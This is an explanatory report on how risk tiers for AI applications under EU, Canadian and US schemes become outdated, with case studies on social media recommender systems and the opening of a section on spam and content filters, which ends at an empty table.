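# How Risk Classifications of AI Applications Go Out of Date

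## What is a risk tier, and how does one go out of date?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do so by sorting systems into a few categories, called risk tiers, based on expected harm, and attaching duties to each tier. A system in the bottom tier usually carries no duties, while one in the top tier may be illegal. Somebody, often the company that built the system, assigns the tier at one point in time, usually before public release. Afterward, the company upgrades the system to a stronger model, customers find new uses for the system, and a few thousand users become several million. If the tier stays the same through these changes, its duties stop matching the harm.

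An outdated tier can be too low, which leaves people exposed to a system that nobody had to test, or too high, which makes a company pay for testing and paperwork on something harmless. Reclassification corrects either error by moving a system or a type of use to a higher or lower tier.

Risk tiers are more complicated than a single set of rules for all AI, but they are usually defended on grounds of proportionality, the principle of EU law that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. Gil Gasiola explains in *Rebuilding the pyramid* how this principle shaped the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system so broadly that it covers many applications that pose no threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. Mandatory duties on all of them would have been excessive, so the drafters kept the broad definition and used tiers to limit which applications have those duties.

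Regulators of farms, food and banks had a more practical motive. They have limited staff, and most of the sites they oversee are not very dangerous, so they send their inspectors to the few that are. The legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2012) write in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that "'Low risk' means 'low priority'", so a low rating in such a system is partly a decision about where to inspect.

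### Three schemes

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Risk, in the Act's sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
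- High risk: providers may sell these systems only if they meet the Act's main safety duties, such as risk assessment, activity logs and human oversight. Software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers belongs here.
- Transparency risk: chatbot users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no rules. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this level.

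A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to check the product. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. The duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028, so companies are now classifying their systems before the duties apply.

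People often draw the four levels as a pyramid, which Gil Gasiola considers a distortion. The transparency duties can apply alongside the duties of another tier, so a chatbot that screens job applicants would have to meet both. The pyramid also omits systems that work in an Annex III area but pose no significant risk there, though these have their own rules.

Most of the EU classification depends on intended purpose, which the law defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) locate that purpose in the instructions for use, the advertising and sales statements, and the technical documentation. The provider therefore makes the first decision by comparing its own description of the product with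 the list, under the supervision of national authorities. By definition, the intended purpose excludes misuse, even misuse the provider could have foreseen.

Under the draft, if a company presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement, such as having a person make the final decision, does not affect the tier under the draft either, because it does not change what the system is for. The draft is the Commission's interpretation and is not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

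Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that sorts each project into one of four impact levels. In the version online in 2024, 51 questions about risk yielded up to 126 points. A project with up to 25% of the points was at Level I (little or no impact), one with 26–50% at Level II, one with 51–75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Broadly, Level I is for decisions with brief, reversible effects and Level IV is for those with permanent effects.

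Another 34 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the 46 points available on them may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction can move a project to a lower level. For example, a project with 36 risk points, about 29% of the maximum, is at Level II, but the deduction lowers its score to 30.6, about 24%, which is Level I. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they must update it when the system's functionality or scope of use changes.

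The third scheme covers US federal agencies' own use of AI and comes from a memorandum, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025). It has a single raised tier, "high-impact". A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then follow minimum practices that include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for affected people to appeal. The memorandum presumes that fifteen categories of use, including medical diagnosis and federal hiring, are high-impact. An official who thinks a particular case does not meet the definition must explain why in writing, and the agency's chief AI officer can revisit any such finding at any time.

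Translation software would be classified on different grounds under the three schemes. In a US agency, it is presumptively high-impact when its translation directly informs an agency decision, and otherwise probably not. In Canada, the level would depend on a department's answers to questions about the decision it wants to automate. In the EU, the tier would depend mainly on what the seller says the software is for.

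### What officials have called minimal risk

Official examples of the bottom tier record what regulators expected at the time. When EU negotiators reached their political agreement in December 2023, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* said that "AI-enabled recommender systems or spam filters" would get a "free-pass". A recommender system selects and ranks what each user sees, such as the next video or product. The Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) listed spam filters and AI-enabled video games, and its current overview still uses those two examples.

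Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has a longer list of applications that pose no particular risk and face few rules or none. It includes email spam filters, "personalised product suggestions", customer service chatbots and computer games. Later in the same guide, the regulator places "recommendation algorithms" in the limited-risk tier, which carries transparency duties. Product suggestions are a kind of recommendation, so the regulator has put one type of software in two tiers without explaining the difference.

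These lists are illustrations for the public and have no legal force. They also name kinds of software, whereas the Act classifies systems by their purpose. A spam filter is minimal-risk only because none of the Act's bans, listed uses or other duties covers it. If a provider sold the same text classifier to screen job applications, the system would be high-risk.

### Out of date, mistaken or amended

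A classification is out of date when the facts have changed enough that applying the scheme's original criteria to the system today would give a different tier. Two other situations look similar from outside but call for different remedies.

A tier can be wrong from the start. A company might file software for ranking job candidates as an office productivity tool, which better enforcement would address. Honest errors happen too. Canada's questionnaire can produce them because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know an answer. A project with many unknowns at the design stage will therefore tend to look safer than it is, although the second assessment gives the department a chance to correct this.

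In the second, lawmakers change the criteria. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, both loosened and tightened them. Euronews (2026) reported, on the day of the political agreement in May, that the high-risk category had previously included products classed as machinery, such as smart home appliances. The same law added the ninth ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A "nudification" app can therefore move from lawful to prohibited without any change to its code. Lawmakers often rewrite criteria because the technology has advanced beyond them, so the boundary is not always clear. The distinction still matters when counting tier changes, because a change made through a political bargain is poor evidence that anyone was monitoring the systems in that tier.

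The EU scheme adds a complication because it has criteria at two levels. A provider checks whether its system's purpose is on the Annex III list. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them if they meet conditions set in the Act. It does this by delegated act, a rule that changes parts of an EU law without a full new law. A type of use can therefore meet the conditions for joining the list before the Commission has added it. In that case, a provider that finds its system is not on the list is correct, but the list is out of date.

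We can only tell these cases apart if we have a record of what people knew when they assigned the tier. Canadian departments publish their final assessments, so outsiders can compare the answers with what happened later. US agencies must publish summaries of the cases they exempted from the high-impact presumption. In the EU, providers of minimal-risk systems need not keep any such record, because the Act imposes no requirements on them.

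### Five routes from a correct low tier to a wrong one

A rough formula helps to show where a change can enter:

expected harm = people exposed × probability of harm per person × severity of each harm

None of the three schemes calculates this product. It is a simplification, and some harms are hard to quantify this way, since there is no agreed unit for an unfair rejection or a lost right of appeal. But it distinguishes changes that regulators tend to treat as the same.

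The first way a risk tier can go out of date is that the system becomes more capable. A provider can update the model inside a product without changing its name, customers or advertised purpose, and the update may make harm more likely or more severe. The Executive Office of the President covers this with the term "significant modification", which includes any change in functionality, structure or performance that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Capability matters less directly under the European Commission's draft. If a system is sold as broadly useful, high-risk uses count as part of its purpose particularly where its capabilities make them feasible. On that reading, a general writing assistant too weak to rank job applicants could be outside the high-risk tier, and a later version that ranks them well could be inside it even if the marketing hasn't changed. Greater capability can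 also make an existing tier too strict, because a more accurate system makes fewer errors.

The second way a risk tier goes out of date is that the system is put to new uses, which is known as function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. "Imperceptibly" matters because each extension of a system looks like a small step in the same direction, so nobody stops to reassess. Yet at some point the system is doing a different kind of thing, and Koops argues that the main function of alleging function creep is to make that jump visible and start a debate about it.

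An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, not an occasional departure, because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. A regulator could wait for reports of creep if it were exceptional, but if it is routine, a tier tied to a system's original purpose will eventually go out of date, and the regulator needs to plan for that. The AI Now view seems to fit general-purpose systems, which companies sell on their flexibility, better than it fits a narrow tool such as a spam filter.

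EU law covers abrupt changes of purpose. Anyone who changes the purpose of a system already on the market, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the duties of a provider. This rule works when an identifiable company decides to make the change, but less well for the gradual drift that Koops describes, in which thousands of users each extend a system's use slightly and none of them could say when its purpose changed.

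The third way a risk tier can go out of date is that the application gains more users. Suppose a recipe app suggests meals, and each year one user in 10,000 follows a bad suggestion and loses five days to illness. Suppose also that a regulator puts a system in its higher tier once expected harm passes 1,000 days of illness a year. The app, the regulator and all the numbers in this example are invented.

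| Invented example | People exposed | Probability per person per year | Severity (days of illness) | Expected harm (days per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Second year | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 250 |
| Third year | 4,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The app crosses the limit when it gains its two-millionth user, although its software and the risk to each person are the same as at launch. An engineer who tested the app in the third year would get the same result as in the first. If the maker cut the probability to one in 50,000, expected harm at four million users would fall to 400 days, and the higher tier would also be out of date.

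Reach multiplies the app's benefits as well as its harms, and the value of dinner plans to four million people could offset the extra illness. That is a fair argument against banning popular products, but a weaker one against giving them more duties, because much of the cost of testing and documentation is fixed. A safety study that is a heavy burden for an app with 50,000 users costs very little per person at four million. The choice of limit matters more, because a regulator who set a limit on harm per person would never move the app to a higher tier, however many users it gained.

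The existing schemes are closer to the per-person approach. The EU definition of intended purpose does not depend on how many people use a system, and the US definition concerns effects on an individual or entity. Some rules do partly account for scale. US agencies may run pilot projects without the full minimum practices only while the projects stay limited in scale and duration. Canadian departments must reassess a system when its scope of use changes, and a large expansion might well count as such a change. The European Commission also names wide use as a possible source of systemic risk for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the base for other products.

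The fourth route is combination. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a model rated low-risk in isolation can produce high-risk outcomes once someone builds it into a larger chain of decisions, even if no component is faulty. For example, a program that extracts dates and job titles from documents does clerical work, but if its output feeds a program that ranks candidates, a misread date can keep someone from getting an interview. Paz adds that companies can also exploit the boundaries between systems by splitting a high-risk system into modules that each fall below the high-risk threshold. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often either problem occurs. Still, the US presumption about translation depends on whether the output informs an agency decision, which suggests that at least one government has considered the risk of combining systems.

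In the fifth route, people learn that the system was doing more harm than they had thought, even though neither the system nor its use has changed. Researchers might find, for example, that the recipe app's bad suggestions affect one user in 1,000. At 500,000 users, the estimate of expected harm would then rise from 250 days to 2,500, although the true figure was 2,500 all along. This resembles a tier that was wrong from the start, and the sensible way to tell the two apart is to ask what the classifier could reasonably have known. A low tier has gone out of date if the evidence available at the time supported it, but it was a mistake if the classifier ignored evidence against it. People may also learn that they had overestimated the harm, in which case the tier should come down.

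### How regulators handle sites they have rated low-risk

Environmental regulators faced these problems before AI regulators did. Black and Baldwin worked with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, whose low-risk cases include septic tanks, dry cleaners and small oil-pumping sites. They argue that a regulator should ask two questions about every low rating. The first is whether the risk would be low without any safeguards (an inherently low risk) or is low only because somebody manages it well (a net low risk). The second is whether the risk is stable or could change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews its strategy.

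The two questions divide minimal-tier AI applications into different groups. A computer opponent in an offline chess game is inherently low-risk and probably stable. A customer-service chatbot that is safe only because its operator blocks medical questions is a net low risk, and it stops being one when the operator removes the block. Canada's 15% deduction for safeguards produces net ratings of this kind. The recipe app belongs to a third group, where the risk is low for each user but liable to accumulate across users.

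Regulators can easily miss accumulated risk because of what Black and Baldwin call bundling, the choice of which unit to assess. In their example, a farm washing out its milking parlour puts very little effluent into the river, so a regulator that scores each site will correctly rate every farm as low-risk, even though the activity poses a huge risk across thousands of farms. A scheme that assesses AI one system at a time could likewise rate a hundred similar products as minimal-risk without assessing their combined risk.

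Organisational pressures also distort ratings. Divisions inside an agency may overstate their risks to attract money, and an agency may define only as many high risks as it has staff to manage. Where higher-risk firms pay higher fees, as in the environmental agencies, the need for income can push sites into a higher category. Some tiers are therefore wrong for reasons unrelated to any change in the site.

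Black and Baldwin also surveyed officials about how they kept track of low-risk sites. With some exceptions, the agencies used the same tools as for dangerous sites (routine monitoring, audits and inspections) but less often or less intensively. Respondents thought their agencies were generally good at noticing when a risk had changed, mainly through inspections and regular reports. Many also said that spotting such changes was very challenging, that it often happened in response to complaints, and that the government's drive to reduce regulatory burdens was making it harder. The officials were judging their own work, and senior staff were less satisfied than field staff, so the more positive answers warrant some caution.

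However, Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on whether firms comply, and that longer gaps between visits barely speed up the decline in compliance. If so, a regulator can pull back from low-risk sites with less harm than critics fear. But risk can rise even when firms comply. A river can fill with effluent while every farm along it keeps to its permit, and a regulator that checks only permit compliance will not detect the pollution through its own inspections.

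According to the London School of Economics (LSE), Scotland's environmental regulator has applied the framework to petrol stations, dry cleaners and water treatment operations. The regulator already had a record of those sites, and an inspector who visits a dry cleaner once every three years can still notice a new chemical. The AI Act, however, requires no registration, reports or visits for a system in the minimal tier. Unless another law requires them, an authority will probably learn of a change to such a system from a complaint, a journalist or an outside researcher.

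## What happened after recommenders were treated as low-risk?

In December 2023, the European Commission promised recommender systems a "free-pass" under the AI Act. By then, these systems had been selecting people's news for more than a decade, and UN investigators had criticised Facebook in 2018 over the spread of hatred in Myanmar. Recommenders are therefore an awkward example of a tier going out of date, because some of the evidence of harm is older than the tier. There is also little proof that ranking caused the worst outcomes, and the best experiments measure fairly small effects.

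### How a ranking system works

A large site has more posts, videos or products than anyone could look at, so a recommender picks some and puts them in order. For each candidate it estimates the probability that this particular user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. The company gives each action a weight, and the system adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

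The item with the highest score goes to the top. The weights matter a great deal, as a small invented example shows.

| Invented example | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 10 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The recommender ranks the photo first as long as a reply is worth less than three likes, and the insult first if a reply is worth more. This switch can happen because someone at the company decides that replies are a good sign of interest, even if nobody there wants more insults in the feed. The product's intended purpose, which mostly determines its EU tier, does not change.

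The probabilities come from past behaviour, and *From Categorical to Contextual* (Nannini, 2025) describes the usual methods. Collaborative filtering compares users, so if people who bought the same tent as you also bought a certain stove, the shop suggests the stove. Matrix factorisation, a common version, represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and each item as a matching list, then combines the two to predict the user's interest in the item.

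A recommender collects new data from how users respond to what it shows them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that worries many researchers, in which people engage with posts that match their politics, the system responds by showing more of them, and the feed narrows. The paper presents this loop as a hypothesis, on which earlier studies disagree.

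Online shops were suggesting products with such methods by the late 1990s, and the same arithmetic works for news stories. Social networks originally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, but Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a quarter of US adults report social media as their main source of news, and Facebook alone passed three billion monthly users worldwide in 2023. A bad product suggestion wastes a few seconds, but a bad ranking of news can do more harm, and the growth in users multiplied that possible harm.

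### Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. The following March the chairman of the UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

The United Nations investigators were more careful in their written report. They called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and they judged the company's response slow and ineffective. But they wrote that somebody independent still had to examine how far posts had led to real violence, and they regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech for Myanmar specifically.

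Facebook commissioned its own review from the non-profit consultancy BSR, which kept editorial control. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted around 60 people, in a country with about 20 million Facebook users. BSR said the assessment was neither an audit nor an investigation of human rights violations. Among other things, it recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, which anyone judging the ranking system would need to know. Responding for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted that the company had not done enough before that year. News outlets treated this as a mea culpa, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the BSR report anodyne and argued that it gave a different picture.

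There is good evidence that people used Facebook to incite hatred and that the company reacted too slowly, but little evidence about the recommender's role. Hateful posts can also reach people through groups, private messages and accounts they already follow, and the army and extremist groups were spreading the same ideas offline. Nobody had a comparison group of users without the ranked feed.

The case is more informative about severity. BSR prioritised harms by factors including how many people they could affect, how serious they were and how likely they were, which is close to the rough formula for expected harm. The same code may mostly rank holiday photos in one country and calls for ethnic violence in another, so a single risk tier for the whole product hides differences in severity between countries.

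### The 2020 election experiments

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of ranking. The largest early ones came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a group of consenting users to a chronological feed and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party) did not change significantly.

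In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory on 23,377 Facebook users. They ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the treatment group's feeds, which reduced such posts to 36.2% of what people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude. One possible reason is that explicitly political content made up only about 7% of what the median US user saw.

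The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the work rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes overlapped with the experiment, so the control group's algorithm was unusually restrictive for part of it. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of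 news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes, which could explain a good part of that gap. However, the two analyses defined "untrustworthy" differently and did not cover exactly the same period. Meta replied that it had been open about the measures, although Wagner said the researchers had not discussed them widely, as Courthouse News reported.

This criticism applies most directly to the results on what people saw, so the null result on attitudes probably still holds. But neither experiment shows what would have happened if people had never used a ranked feed, because the participants had been using one before the experiments began.

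### What the experiments on X added

Gauthier and colleagues came closer to answering that question in the summer of 2023, without help from X (formerly Twitter). X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 active US users who finished the study spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed. Around a quarter of participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

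Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed some of people's political views. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarisation.

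Data from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting suggest why. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal ones. People new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. People who had followed accounts through the algorithm kept seeing posts from those accounts after it was turned off, which could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect.

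However, the participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and more educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not rule out differences in personality. Most of the data on whether people stuck to their assigned feed is self-reported. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents. The study also covered only one platform, under one owner, during a single summer.

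One of the researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that effects of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations are small by convention, but that they appeared after only seven weeks. These effects also conflict with the Facebook results less than they appear to, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more and so could have missed an effect of the size seen on X, although the two teams measured different attitudes.

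In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install an extension that rearranged their feeds for a week, after three days of baseline measurement. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party, the first group ended 2.11 degrees warmer than its control group, and the second ended 2.48 degrees colder than its own. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in US polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06). The researchers also detected changes in anger and sadness while participants were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

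The order of posts can therefore change how people feel about their opponents. The researchers designed the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile. They cut flagged posts by 91%, a far more concentrated change than switching on X's algorithm. This may be why they found an effect on affective polarisation and Gauthier and colleagues did not.

### Romania's annulled election

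On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The president's office then declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Later that month the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly managed the election risks of its recommender, including the risk of coordinated manipulation.

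The suspected method exploits how recommenders rank videos. If a group of accounts likes and shares the same videos, the system may count the videos as popular and show them to real users, whose reactions then spread them further. A recommender can therefore do serious harm even if its provider changes nothing.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many votes TikTok changed. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and might have voted for Georgescu anyway, and there was no comparison group. The court also objected to undeclared campaign funding, so its ruling did not rest on a measurement of the recommender's effect. The results from X make it plausible that a feed can shift some opinions within weeks, but they can't be used to estimate how many Romanian votes changed.

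### Addictive design

Other cases concern how long people stay on a platform, whatever the content. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and within months the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the reward programme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design broke EU law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The following month a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Both companies disputed the verdict.

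A final decision may differ from a preliminary view, and a jury's finding about one person is weak evidence about the average user. The recommender is also one of several features in these cases, so its share of the harm is hard to estimate.

The political experiments help a little here, because they suggest that ranking makes people use a platform more. Guess and colleagues found that removing the ranked feed substantially reduced time on Facebook and Instagram, and Gauthier and colleagues found that adding it increased engagement on X. But heavy use is not the same as addiction, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. Their participants were also adults, while the strongest legal complaints are about children. In its 2026 review of the AI Act's lists, the Commission flagged addictive design for monitoring but did not change its tier.

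### Europe's rejected amendment and its other law

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some social media recommenders to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers would have had to meet the Act's main safety duties before putting such a system into service. The amendment made reach part of the classification, because it applied only to platforms that the EU had designated as very large. Negotiators rejected it, according to MLex's *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, and the final Act has no such entry.

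Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, such as propaganda tools. A feed that shifts opinion as a side effect of maximizing clicks would not normally qualify, since its provider intends it to hold attention. This probably excludes feeds even when they spread propaganda made with a tool that is covered.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, does regulate recommenders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), these companies must assess the risks of their services, including their recommenders, take steps to reduce those risks, and explain the systems' design and logic to regulators on request. The risks include effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The law requires an assessment every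 year and another before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok allegedly skipped this pre-launch assessment for its reward programme.

The same paper calls the rules on recommenders "weak and limited in their scope". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written while the DSA was still a proposal, gives some reasons for this. Companies generally reduce risks after they have made the main design choices and built the system, and no single set of measurements suits every recommender. A company that picks its own measures of polarisation or wellbeing can pick ones that make its system look good.

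Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this roughly as a feed without personalisation, and notes that it extends to advertising. The X results raise a doubt about this remedy, because if a ranked feed changes whom people follow, a user who opts out later will still see many of the accounts the algorithm introduced. The option would then protect new users better than long-standing ones, although nobody has tested this on a feed offered under the DSA.

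### Canada's proposal and Meta's reply

Canada nearly made the opposite choice. In November 2023, its government listed seven classes of "high-impact" system for its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). According to *Bill C-27*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, the fourth class covered the moderation and prioritisation of content on search engines and social media, and other classes covered hiring, health care and policing. The government said it was concerned about freedom of expression, because an automated system might treat dialects differently or misread the context of a remark. That argument applies better to removing posts than to ranking them, and it leaves out most of the harms described above.

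Meta asked for the whole class to be deleted, arguing in *Canada Bill C-27 (AIDA)* (2024) that the other classes involve decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that ordering posts does not. It also warned of government overreach into speech and said the class would put Canada out of step with the US and the EU. Meta was right about the EU's AI Act, since negotiators had dropped Parliament's amendment about two months earlier, but the DSA already imposed risk duties on Meta's feeds.

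Although Meta has an obvious interest here, its main point, that no single ranking of posts denies anyone a job or a loan, is serious. But a test based on individual decisions will miss harm made up of small effects on very many people, which is the kind the experiments on X measured. The risk tier depends on whether the test counts only harm from individual decisions or also these combined effects, and choosing between the two tests involves values as much as evidence.

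The lawyer Barry Sookman opposed the class for another reason. He regards misinformation that platforms promote as one of the greatest risks to democracy, but he wanted Parliament to address it in a separate online harms law and weigh free speech properly there. AIDA lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the high-impact label for content ranking never took effect.

### The profiling rule

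Some recommenders may be high-risk under the AI Act even without Parliament's amendment. A system with a use listed in Annex III is normally exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Nannini points out that no system that profiles people can use this exemption. Personalised recommenders almost necessarily profile people, because the Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other personal aspects.

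The rule matters only for systems already in the areas Annex III covers. A music service profiles its listeners but stays in the bottom tier because suggesting songs is not on the list. A job site differs because the employment entry names targeted job advertisements. Nannini also discusses a university tool that suggests courses, but whether it counts would depend on how closely its purpose matches the education entry. Oddly, a course recommender used by a few thousand students could be subject to the Act's full safety duties, while a feed that ranks news for hundreds of millions of people is subject to none of them.

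Nannini instead objects that the rule treats useful personalisation like manipulation and may push companies towards cruder or more opaque systems that avoid profiling. He proposes that courts judge "significant risk" by four factors: how much weight a recommendation has in the final decision, how easily people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much control users keep. These factors are sensible, but the Act makes profiling systems ineligible for the exemption whatever their level of risk. A court would have to depart from the text to apply them, so legislators could adopt the test more easily than judges.

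MLex suggests that social media recommenders might also come back into scope through the employment area of Annex III, which covers access to self-employment. The reasoning is presumably that many creators and sellers depend on platform rankings for their living, but this interpretation is untested.

### Does a second law count as reclassification?

The DSA was not a later reclassification of recommenders. It did not move them to another tier of the AI Act, and the EU adopted it in 2022, before Parliament voted on its amendment. A count of tier changes should therefore record a rejected proposal for recommenders and no reclassification.

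The duties placed on recommenders matter more to users than the risk label. Under the DSA, companies that run the largest feeds must assess their risks every year and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which is hard to reconcile with a "free-pass". Unlike the AI Act's list of uses, the DSA applies its strictest duties above a set number of users and repeats them every year. This leaves a gap for smaller platforms. One with 30 million EU users, for example, must explain the main parameters of its recommender but has no duty to assess the recommender's effects on elections or children.

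It is harder to say whether the bottom tier is out of date. The Commission knew about Myanmar in 2023, so it can't claim it didn't know how severe the harm could be, but the results of the X experiments came out later and the causal evidence is still mixed. The most defensible reason for the low tier is that another law, the DSA, manages the risk. In Black and Baldwin's terms, that makes it a net low risk, one that is low only because a safeguard is in place. If the EU weakened the DSA or stopped enforcing it, the case for the bottom tier would weaken too, even if the AI Act and the recommenders stayed the same.

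## When did spam and content filters become consequential?

The European Commission still gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, which is plainly right for a small office's junk folder. But the same kind of software also deletes war footage, closes people's accounts and blocks dangerous requests to advanced AI models. These uses became serious at different times. YouTube's filters were removing videos from Syria by 2017, the filtering of campaign email became a political dispute after the 2020 US election, and filters became a main safeguard on some general-purpose models in 2025.

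### How a filter decides

A spam filter gives each message a score, which is roughly the probability that the recipient doesn't want it. The score depends on things like the sender's record, the wording, the links and what other people did with similar messages. If the score is above a cut-off, the message goes to the spam folder.

The filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a legitimate message, and a miss lets spam through. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the right cut-off depends on how bad each error is:

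cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If losing a real email is 19 times as bad as seeing a junk one, the filter should block a message only when it is at least 95% likely to be spam. The threshold drops to 5% if letting a bad message through is 19 times as bad as blocking a good one.

Suppose an email service handles 10 billion messages a day, half of them legitimate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

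| Invented example | Legitimate messages blocked | Per day | Spam let through | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
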